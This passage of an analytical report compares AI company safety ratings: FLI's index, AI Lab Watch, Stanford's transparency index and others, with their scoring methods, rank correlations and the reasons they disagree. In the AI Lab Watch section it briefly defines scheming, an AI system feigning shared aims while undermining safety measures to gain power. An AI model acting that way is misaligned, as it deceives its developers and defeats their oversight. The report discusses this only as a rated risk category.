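Anthropic's result shows how much this scoring lets strong domains compensate for weak ones. Anthropic received a D+ for existential safety, which means it scored at least 1.3 and below 1.7. If it had scored zero there, with no plan, no monitoring and no safety research, its total would have fallen to about 2.4, which would still have been a C+ and first place.

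Removing the existential safety domain altogether would raise Anthropic's overall score from 2.66 to between roughly 2.85 and 2.93, a B-. Its current score across six domains equals 15.96 points, and the new range comes from subtracting between 1.3 and 1.7 for existential safety and dividing the rest by five. OpenAI would rise to between 2.4 and 2.5, a C+, and Google DeepMind to about 2.2, still a C. The order of the top four would not change.

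FLI's headline that no company earned more than a C+ therefore depends on its decision to grade existential safety. FLI justifies that decision by saying that leading researchers consider planning for existential safety urgent and that the main governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. That is a good reason to include the domain, but if the danger is as great as FLI believes, it is less clear why the domain should count for a sixth of the overall grade, the same as information sharing.

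### Governance and whistleblowing

The governance domain covers whether a company's legal structure and daily operations hold it accountable for the effects of its AI systems. One of its four indicators concerns legal structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing. Risk officers and internal audit, which many people would consider part of governance, come under safety frameworks.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. A separate trust, whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation controls a public benefit corporation, and a committee of the foundation oversees safety across the group. xAI became a benefit corporation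 in 2023 but gave up that status in May 2024, and SpaceX has since bought it. The other six developers are ordinary for-profit companies or belong to one.

FLI's staff scored each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most based on international standards, and averaged the results across five areas. Anthropic got 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while no other company got more than 1.0. The four leaders generally offer several ways to report a concern and forbid retaliation. None promises to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends, and none has an outside body certify that its system works.

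Google DeepMind's score shows how much the survey can matter. The company has not published its whistleblowing policy, and its score for the policy's quality rests largely on what it told FLI. It still scored slightly higher than OpenAI, which publishes its policy. Google can lose credit on a separate transparency indicator, and FLI publishes the survey answers, but outsiders can't compare those answers with the policy itself.

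The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba were inconsistent with their policies. Meta's is the clearest case. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a memoir about the company. Meta used an agreement she had signed when she left to obtain an emergency arbitration ruling that barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. FLI's item scores contained a warning of this, because Meta got zero on whether it states that such agreements can't prevent someone from reporting a safety concern.

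The evidence against the other three companies is weaker. A former Google DeepMind engineer has told a British employment tribunal that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work. Google disputes this. In a second Google case on the grading sheet, a judge dismissed all of the employee's claims. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, but said the reason was sexual discrimination. In 2021, Alibaba dismissed an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault. Most of these disputes had little to do with AI safety, though they may still show how a company treats people who complain. Reviewers had to decide how much to rely on accounts that were contested and sometimes old.

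Reviewers also disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, where FLI found no reports of retaliation. Some saw too little to evaluate, while others noted the lack of incidents. All three companies failed the domain. The failing grades seem fair as a measure of accountability, since a company with no visible policy and little press coverage could suppress complaints without outsiders hearing of it. They are not evidence that any of the three has done so.

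### Four editions

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), seven experts graded the first edition in November 2024. Mistral joined the index only in the latest edition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have held the top three places since at least the summer of 2025. The Winter 2025 edition is the best comparison for the current one because it had the same six domains and FLI kept all 35 of its indicators.

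| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | -0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | -0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | -0.07 |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | -0.52 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | -0.24 |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | -0.55 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | -0.11 |

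FLI marks OpenAI's fall from C+ to C with a downward arrow. The company's score dropped by 0.03 points, to just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Google DeepMind lost more than twice as much but has no arrow, because both of its scores are in the C range.

A change of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI became less safe. Between the editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Jessica Newman of Berkeley left the panel, and Trager joined. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one had given OpenAI a B instead of a C, the domain score would have risen by a seventh of a point and the total by about 0.024, probably enough to restore the C+. With fewer reviewers, one person's opinion would have mattered even more.

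OpenAI's domain grades changed more than its overall grade. Since the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) Winter 2025 index, its grades have fallen from B to C+ in risk assessment, from C+ to C in governance and from B to B- in information sharing. They have risen from C- to C in current harms and from D to D+ in existential safety. In 2026, FLI added indicators on serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain. These may have limited OpenAI's gain there, but they don't explain the falls in other domains.

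Anthropic's risk assessment grade also dropped from B to C+. Both companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have become stricter about what counts as independent testing. FLI's summary of the reviewers' comments fits either explanation.

The changes lower in the table are harder to attribute to chance. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, far more than a single reviewer could cause by changing one domain grade. Part of the change may still reflect how much the companies disclosed. xAI, which answered the Winter 2025 survey but not the 2026 one, fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta, which answered the 2026 survey but not the earlier one, rose from sixth to fourth. The survey is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Meta had also published a fuller safety framework and reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at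 xAI.

### Confidential grades and awkward indicators

FLI publishes a lot of evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed, so the index's reliability is unknown. A C could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave an A and half gave an F. FLI also doesn't say how many people graded each domain. It could publish the number of reviewers and the spread of their grades without naming anyone. Readers could then judge whether a gap of 0.3 between two companies deserves attention.

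FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts set their own weights and keeping grades consistent. It also accepts that seven people can't cover every relevant subject and that their backgrounds affect their judgement. One advantage of this discretion over SaferAI's fixed weights is that an expert who spots one very serious failing can give the whole domain a low grade. The disadvantage is that a company can't work out how much any particular improvement would raise its grade.

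The report also contains some careless errors. It gives OpenAI a C in the grade table but a C+ in the "Results" text. OpenAI's score of 2.28 supports the C. The report also says that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, which is true but misleading because the best grade was a D+. The methodology describes the governance domain with a sentence that belongs to information sharing, although the grading sheet sent to reviewers has the right description. None of these errors changes a score, but the one about OpenAI is unfortunate because it concerns the edition's most prominent downgrade.

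Two of the ten information-sharing indicators raise a more serious problem. One records whether a company answered FLI's survey. Including it is defensible because answering outsiders' questions is a form of transparency, but a company that answers can benefit twice, once for taking part and again when its answers supply evidence for other indicators. If a reviewer weighted all ten indicators equally, the survey would count for a sixtieth of the total. The difference between an A and an F on it would then change the total by about 0.07 points, more than three times the amount by which OpenAI missed a C+.

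The other indicator records whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025. This open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Z.ai's chief executive signed, as did a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of those three companies' leaders did. A company could manage its risks well or badly whatever its view of a ban, so the indicator measures a policy position more than conduct. The report doesn't name the letter's organiser. It should do so and disclose any part FLI played, because FLI would have a conflict of interest if it gave companies credit for supporting its own campaign.

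### FLI as rater and campaigner

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is open about its views. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and lists the index beside projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several members of the panel share its concerns. When the 2026 grades came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff".

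Outside reviewers assign the grades, which limits FLI's influence, but FLI chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence they see. A panel of people worried about AI will probably grade every company more harshly than a panel of sceptics would. This affects the absolute grades more than the ranking. FLI's views can still affect the ranking, because one indicator gives credit to companies whose leaders speak publicly about extreme risks. Sceptics could reasonably call that a reward for agreeing with FLI, though FLI's defenders could answer that a company which dismisses a danger is unlikely to prepare for it.

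The companies have some incentive to cooperate with a critic. In announcing the Winter 2025 edition for FLI, Cumming presented five companies' participation in the survey as a win for transparency. Tegmark told Axios in 2026 that companies had at first shown little or no interest in the survey, but that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions." He may well be right, but he has a stake in the index's success and gave no example of a practice that had changed.

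Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts. Mistral releases its model weights, so its customers can adapt the models and add safety controls that suit their use. It argued that open models also guard against a few companies privately deciding what is safe for everyone else.

The complaint has some merit. One indicator scores companies on whether they stop people from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very hard to prevent once anyone can download the weights. But another indicator favours open models because, as FLI notes, releasing weights gives outside researchers deep access. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek also release weights, and all three scored higher than Mistral. Openness also doesn't explain Mistral's lack of a safety framework. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, which call for one, and could publish it without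 changing how it releases its models.

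## Item-by-item checklists: AI Lab Watch and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

FLI's reviewers decide for themselves how much each piece of evidence matters. Checklist ratings, such as AI Lab Watch and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, instead set the criteria and their weights in advance. AI Lab Watch was one person's list of actions that companies should take to avert an AI catastrophe, weighted by how much he thought each mattered. The Stanford index gives a company one point for each item it has disclosed from a list of 100 pieces of information.

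### AI Lab Watch

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024, describing it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unfunded, unaffiliated and "just me". The first version had categories for deployment, training, security and internal governance, among others. Some early readers thought it focused too much on AI systems escaping human control and gave companies too much credit for promises they could easily break. Others objected that companies lost marks for releasing model weights. Stein-Perlman agreed that the deployment criteria had flaws.

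In May 2025 he replaced this version with one he had rewritten from scratch, which had seven categories. The July 2025 scores on AI Lab Watch were as follows:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
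| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

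Scheming means an AI system pretends to share its developer's aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to prepare to catch such systems, especially when using new models internally. Extreme security means that, by the time AI greatly speeds up research, companies can protect model weights and code even from the world's most capable hackers. The rebuilt version had no category for internal governance, although the site kept separate pages on companies' commitments and on incidents that raised doubts about their integrity.

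Anthropic's 44% for risk assessment, multiplied by the category's weight of 27%, contributed 11.9 points to its total. The full calculation is:

(0.27 × 44) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.14 × 68) + (0.12 × 12) + (0.12 × 3) + (0.08 × 35) + (0.06 × 14) = 27.5

Risk assessment and safety research supplied 21.4 of those points. Scheming prevention, the second most important category by weight, supplied only 0.6.

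Stein-Perlman weighted each category by its importance to safety and by how informative its criteria were. A category may therefore have a low weight because it is hard to assess from outside, even if it matters a great deal. His choice of weights had little effect on the order of the leading companies. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The choice of criteria and the scores given for them matter more, and both depended on one person's judgement.

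### What a score of 27% means

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed the words more than the numbers, and that the scores and weights were "largely judgment calls". When he announced the rebuild in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author didn't feel good about them. Another reader, Anders Lindström, called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean.

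In reply to Hatfield-Dodds, Stein-Perlman said the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought a more cautious presentation would lose real information, and he knew of no good way to make the numbers less prominent. A designer of the site added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts, such as categories where companies differed widely.

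These are good reasons to keep the numbers, but they don't answer Lindström. The way scores are calculated suggests an answer. A company would get 100% by fully meeting every criterion on Stein-Perlman's list, so a score of 50% means it earned half the available points, not that it removed half the risk. Even 100% wouldn't establish that a company was safe, because Stein-Perlman left out some important things that are hard to measure.

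Stein-Perlman's written analysis is easier to interpret. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, he called the new version "clearly better" but still totally inadequate. Alongside the rebuilt scorecard, he launched a second site, AISafetyClaims, about companies' risk assessments. That June he published a post titled *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. That conclusion fits his scores for risk assessment, where even the best company got less than half the points.

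### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the index's third edition, was published in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on their flagship models. Of the 100 criteria, 34 cover what went into building the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 cover its use after release. A company gets one point if it discloses enough to meet a criterion and zero if it doesn't.

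Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the evidence and reasoning behind each of Anthropic's scores. Anthropic got a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how website owners can block it. It got zero for its largest public datasets, which it said were proprietary. It also got zero for how it treats the people who produce its training data, because it described their protections but not their pay.

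The researchers asked 23 companies to report on every criterion, and seven did. The researchers compiled reports from public documents for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. The other ten do not appear in the index. Microsoft, Nvidia and Cohere were among those that declined, and the reasons companies gave included being too busy and not being an AI developer.

Two researchers then scored each criterion independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion. If each had given points at random to a third of the criteria, they would have agreed on only about 56%. Neither SaferAI nor FLI publishes a comparable figure. Companies also saw their draft scores and could correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by 9.7 points.

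| Company | Score out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Small fall | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | -5 | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | -6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | -2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | -14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | -29 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | Researchers |
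| Mistral | 18 | -37 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | New | Researchers |

Wan and colleagues report inconsistent scores for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The table uses the higher score for each because only those produce the published average of 40.69.

Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the rest. Preparing a report helps because a company can disclose facts that no outsider could find. But companies that decline may also be generally more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked six criteria that depend on something already public, such as released weights or terms of use. Companies that prepared reports met an average of 4.6 of these, and the others met 3.5, so both explanations are probably partly right.

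### How far transparency fell

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the results, in which the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. Most of that 17-point drop comes from changes in which companies were scored, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 points, while the nine companies that Wan and colleagues had also scored in 2024 averaged 49. Among the eight of those nine with exact figures for both years, the average fell by just under six points.

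Even that smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers had replaced much of the checklist. Only nine criteria stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some of the others became stricter. In earlier editions, a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it deliberately trained for.

Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the energy it used for training, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Seven of the nine returning companies lost points overall. Transparency probably declined at most of them, though by much less than the fall in the headline average suggests.

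### Why disclosure and sound risk management can come apart

A company can get a point for disclosing a bad practice, or for admitting that it doesn't know what its practice is. Under the scoring rules, a developer that says it is unaware of its data workers' conditions gets the point for disclosing how they are treated. Wan and colleagues adopted a similar rule for other items after talking to companies. For example, a developer that rents computing power may not know how much energy its training used, and can get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. This is fair in an index of disclosure, since the company has told the public all it can, but a company that doesn't know such things about its own suppliers isn't managing them well.

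As with SaferAI's ratings, a company gets credit in the Foundation Model Transparency Index for publishing a risk threshold, however high it is. IBM met the criterion for evaluating risks by publishing test scores on subjects such as explicit content, discrimination and substance abuse. None of the seven subjects it listed was specifically about biological weapons or loss of control, two catastrophic risks that are central to AI Lab Watch and FLI's index.

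The total score is also a poor measure of safety, because most of the criteria have little to do with it. Water use in training counts as much as outside testing for dangerous capabilities. Only ten of the 100 criteria are in the two groups that cover a model's risks and built-in safeguards. IBM met nine of these, Anthropic and OpenAI seven each, and Writer four. Yet Writer's total is 26 points higher than Anthropic's and more than double OpenAI's, largely because Writer disclosed far more about its data and computing power.

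Companies often disclose or withhold information for reasons that have little to do with how well they manage risk. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting a model's risks could expose a company to more lawsuits. But businesses that build on a model want assurances about it, which may explain why the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses.

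The two checklists can conflict over what companies should disclose. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to share information about incidents and risks but to withhold some research that would make models more capable. Wan and colleagues award points for releasing model weights, training code and details of a model's design. Google told them that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors or malicious actors to reverse-engineer its models. That argument also serves Google's commercial interests, which is a reason for some scepticism. Wan and colleagues accept that security involves difficult trade-offs but think companies can describe their protections against theft of model weights with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google, did so.

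Disclosure is still useful to anyone judging risk management. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's capabilities. A model trained on a test's questions may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so the missing information makes test results that other raters rely on harder to interpret.

### Two other assessments

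In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley assessed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta against high-priority risk-management practices for general-purpose AI. According to eWeek, they found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees, and called for stronger documentation and controls in areas such as assessing risk and managing models after release. The assessment is closer in subject to SaferAI's ratings than to Stanford's index because it concerns how companies manage risk.

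The AI Pluralism Index, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), instead measures whether the people affected by AI can influence how companies build and use it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani gives equal weight to public participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. A company gets credit for a practice only if a dated public document at a lasting web address shows who decides, how, and with what result, so private assurances and documents behind a login don't count.

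This strict rule leaves many gaps, and Mushkani's way of handling them is the part of the design most useful to other raters. He calculates one score that ignores the criteria for which he found no evidence, one that counts them as zero, and one that counts them as fully met. If he has evidence on four of ten criteria and the company averages 0.5 on those four, the three scores are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8.

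OpenAI led the pilot results with 0.32, and Anthropic came second with 0.20. But Mushkani had evidence for only about 40% of the criteria for OpenAI and 28% for Anthropic, and the scores ignored the rest. If the missing evidence were spread evenly across the four areas, OpenAI's true score could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.73, and Anthropic's from 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap so much that readers can conclude very little from OpenAI's lead. FLI and SaferAI could publish similar ranges to show how much of a low grade comes from missing evidence.

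For safety-critical uses, Mushkani recommends using the score that counts gaps as zero and setting minimums for the total and for each of the four areas. A company with excellent documentation but no accountability would then fail. Neither AI Lab Watch nor Stanford's index sets such minimums, so in both a high score in one area can fully offset a low score in another.

### Judgement, repeatability and upkeep

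Because Stein-Perlman needed nobody else's agreement, he could give a fifth of the total score to scheming, a danger that most companies had barely begun to prepare for. He could also judge whether a company's evidence supported its claims, which can't be done by counting disclosures. But another expert with the same evidence might have produced quite different scores, and with only one scorer, readers can't estimate how different.

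Stanford's yes-or-no criteria are easier to score consistently, and the published reasons let outsiders check individual marks. The scoring is consistent partly because the researchers avoid harder questions. Two scorers can agree that a company has published a risk threshold, but they might disagree about whether it is low enough.

The index is also slow to produce. The 2025 edition took a year, and the results published in December covered the flagship models that companies had in May. To speed up the search for public documents, the researchers tried an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 for the six companies that hadn't prepared reports. On an average of 13 criteria per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and on an average of eight it missed information that they had found. It did best when facts were scattered across many pages and worst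 when finding them required close reading of a long document. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts still had to check everything. Other raters who search public documents by hand may be missing a similar amount.

A single author can publish faster than a large team, but the work depends on that person's time. Stein-Perlman said in a notice on the site that he had stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else. The 2025 scores therefore don't reflect later changes, such as Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety framework.

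## How far the ratings disagree, and why

SaferAI, FLI, AI Lab Watch and Stanford's transparency index all rate Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic ranks first in all four. The ratings differ most on Google DeepMind, which SaferAI places roughly level with Meta and the other three place well above Meta.

The ratings' dates don't match exactly. Stelling and colleagues closed their assessment for SaferAI before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected evidence for its nearest edition, Winter 2025, until 8 November 2025. The table ranks each company only among these five, and Stanford's score is for Google as a whole.

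| Company | SaferAI, 2025 paper | FLI, Winter 2025 | FLI, Summer 2026 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Stanford index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.67, C+ (1st) | 2.66, C+ (1st) | 27% (1st) | 46 (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.31, C+ (2nd) | 2.28, C (2nd) | 17% (3rd) | 35 (3rd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.08, C (3rd) | 2.01, C (3rd) | 21% (2nd) | 41 (2nd) |
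| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.10, D (5th) | 1.32, D+ (4th) | 5% (4th) | 31 (4th) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 1.17, D (4th) | 0.65, F (5th) | 3% (5th) | 14 (5th) |

### Agreement on order

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, using only each company's place and ignoring its score. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give -1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. The usual version, Spearman's, uses the sum of the squared differences between each company's two places.

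| Company | SaferAI | FLI, Winter 2025 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | -2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 6. For n companies, the formula multiplies that sum by 6, divides by n × (n² - 1), and subtracts the result from 1:

1 - (6 × 6) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 - 36 ÷ 120 = 0.7

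Only Meta and Google DeepMind rank differently than in FLI's Summer 2026 order, each by one position. The squared rank differences sum to 2, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.9.

The rise from 0.7 to 0.9 is weak evidence of growing agreement, because SaferAI's scores are the same in both calculations and the whole change comes from Meta and xAI trading places in FLI's index. Only 0.07 points separated them in the winter edition, and if Meta had finished just ahead of xAI then, the winter correlation would also have been 0.9.

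Five companies are too few to show much. They can be ordered in 120 ways, and 14 of those have a correlation of at least 0.7 with any given order, so a random order would reach 0.7 about one time in nine. It would reach 0.9 about one time in 24. Correlations this high are some evidence that the two ratings are related, but little evidence of how strongly.

A high correlation also doesn't prove that two ratings measure the same thing. AI Lab Watch and the Stanford index rank the five companies in the same order, giving a correlation of 1, although AI Lab Watch gives a fifth of its weight to scheming and the Stanford index counts water use. Adding companies brings out more disagreement. The Stanford index and FLI's winter edition cover seven of the same companies, and their correlation is 0.71. xAI comes fourth of the seven in FLI's index and last in Stanford's, while DeepSeek comes sixth in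 FLI's and fourth in Stanford's.

### Why the scores can't be converted

SaferAI gives Anthropic 34% based on a document, and AI Lab Watch gives it 27% based on the company's actions, so the higher score doesn't mean that SaferAI thinks better of the company. FLI used a third method, averaging experts' verdicts in six areas to reach a C+.

Unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit, which both measure temperature, these ratings don't seem to measure the same thing, and no similar formula could convert one into another. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while FLI's Winter 2025 ratings give Meta 1.10 (a D) and Google DeepMind 2.08 (a C). A formula converting SaferAI's percentages into FLI's points would have to turn the higher percentage into the lower grade.

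Converting FLI's points to a percentage of the maximum doesn't make them comparable with SaferAI's scores either. In the Summer 2026 edition, xAI's 0.65 out of a possible 4.3 is 15%, close to its 16% from SaferAI, but Anthropic's 2.66 is 62%, nearly double its 34% from SaferAI. Scores that match can be just as misleading. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and 21%, but they gave Meta 21% and 5%.

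All three raters score even the best company well below full marks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each rater set its own standard for full marks.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Investors have a similar problem with ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance matters. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) investigates why six prominent rating agencies, including MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics, disagree about the same companies.

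*ESG Measurement and Impact* (Berg, 2022) separates three sources of disagreement between ratings. Scope is which attributes a rating includes, measurement is how the rater assesses each attribute, and weight is how the rater combines the results into a total. If two agencies rate a bottling company and only one considers water use, they differ in scope. If both consider it, but one looks at litres per bottle and the other at fines for draining a river, they differ in measurement. If they disagree only on how much water use should count, they differ in weight.

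The agencies use different indicators with different names, so their totals can't be compared item by item. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted the indicators into one common set of categories to find where the disagreement came from. They attribute 56% of it to measurement (agencies scoring a company differently in the same category), 38% to scope (one agency covering a category that another doesn't) and only 6% to weight (how much each category affects the total).

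The large share of the disagreement that comes from measurement is hard for investors to correct. An investor who dislikes an agency's weights can apply different ones, and one who thinks water use is irrelevant can leave it out. Neither adjustment helps if two agencies assess the same company's treatment of its workers and reach different conclusions.

Part of the measurement problem is what *The Divergence of ESG Ratings* (Wang, 2022) calls a rater effect. A company that gets a high score from an agency in one category is more likely to get high scores from that agency in the others. An analyst with a good general opinion of a company may give it the benefit of the doubt in every category.

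Nobody can yet calculate equivalent percentages for the AI ratings, because the method requires scores on comparable items for many companies. SaferAI and FLI have just five rated companies in common, and FLI's panel grades only whole domains. The same three questions can still help explain a particular disagreement.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, the reverse of AI Lab Watch's and FLI's order, and they attribute the difference mostly to scope. SaferAI scores firm commitments in a company's framework, while the other raters also consider safety research and system cards.

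Meta's framework contains more of what SaferAI looks for than Google DeepMind's does. It commits the company to working out how each catastrophe could come about and gives examples, such as an AI system breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. This earned Meta 41% for risk modelling, the highest score of any company. Meta also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind covers more kinds of danger, and is the only company to address all four that SaferAI suggests. But it relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

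Meta leads by only one point, and SaferAI's own marks have moved by more than that. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta 33% for risk identification, including 69% for risk modelling, according to a sheet hosted by the Future of Life Institute (2025). In the later paper these marks fell to 23% and 41%. SaferAI had reorganised some criteria in between, but Meta's framework had probably not changed. The ten-point fall in risk identification, one of four dimensions, would alone have lowered Meta's overall score by 2.5 points, but higher marks elsewhere largely offset it.

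So SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind means little. It is more surprising that SaferAI scores the two so closely. One way to compare the ratings without converting them is to measure where each company falls between xAI's score (0%) and Anthropic's (100%). SaferAI differs from the other raters on Google DeepMind, which its scores put at 22%, compared with 61% for FLI's winter scores, 75% for AI Lab Watch's and 84% for Stanford's. SaferAI's scores put Meta at 28%, within the other raters' range of just below zero to 53%.

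SaferAI's first edition supports the scope explanation. In October 2024, when SaferAI still counted research papers and system cards, it rated Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta "very weak", as Chow reported. Once SaferAI assessed only frameworks, Google DeepMind lost its advantage over Meta. However, SaferAI also changed its scale and Meta published its framework between the two editions, so either change could have contributed.

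AI Lab Watch's category scores show which outside evidence separates Google DeepMind from Meta. Google DeepMind leads by about 16 points in total. Risk assessment, which covers the tests a company has run and what it reported about them, accounts for 7.6 of those points, and safety research accounts for 3.9. Without the research category, Google DeepMind would still have 15% and Meta about 1%.

Weighting explains very little of the disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta. Google DeepMind has a higher grade than Meta in all six domains in both FLI editions, and AI Lab Watch gives it a higher score in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put Meta ahead in either rating. SaferAI's ranking is more sensitive to weights because the two companies' scores are so close. Google DeepMind leads only in risk treatment, but raising that dimension's weight from 25% to 35%, and dividing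 the rest equally among the others, would put it ahead overall by a fraction of a point. Even if risk treatment had all the weight, Google DeepMind would lead by only 27% to 20%.

### The same criteria in other hands

One part of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) index has nearly the same scope as SaferAI's ratings. Its reviewers grade safety frameworks under SaferAI's four headings, and for the Summer 2026 edition FLI also gave them evidence from SaferAI. If differences in scope were the only reason for disagreement, the reviewers' grades should roughly follow SaferAI's scores.

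| Company | SaferAI total | FLI frameworks grade, Winter 2025 | FLI frameworks grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

In Winter 2025, FLI's panel came to a different view from SaferAI. The panel put Google DeepMind level with Anthropic and OpenAI, and put Meta a full letter grade lower, level with xAI. The two raters disagreed even though they had probably read nearly the same documents, since SaferAI's paper takes account of the new frameworks from xAI and Google DeepMind. FLI's reviewers may also have known SaferAI's opinion, because FLI's website hosts the July 2025 marks.

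Some of the difference comes from SaferAI's limited ability to judge the quality of a commitment. FLI's winter report praised Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive and as the only one to define thresholds by outcomes, meaning the harm a model could cause. But it criticized Meta for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and leaving it unclear who would make decisions. FLI's reviewers could mark Meta down for the high trigger, whereas SaferAI's method largely ignores how high a trigger is. In Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon's terms, this is a difference in measurement.

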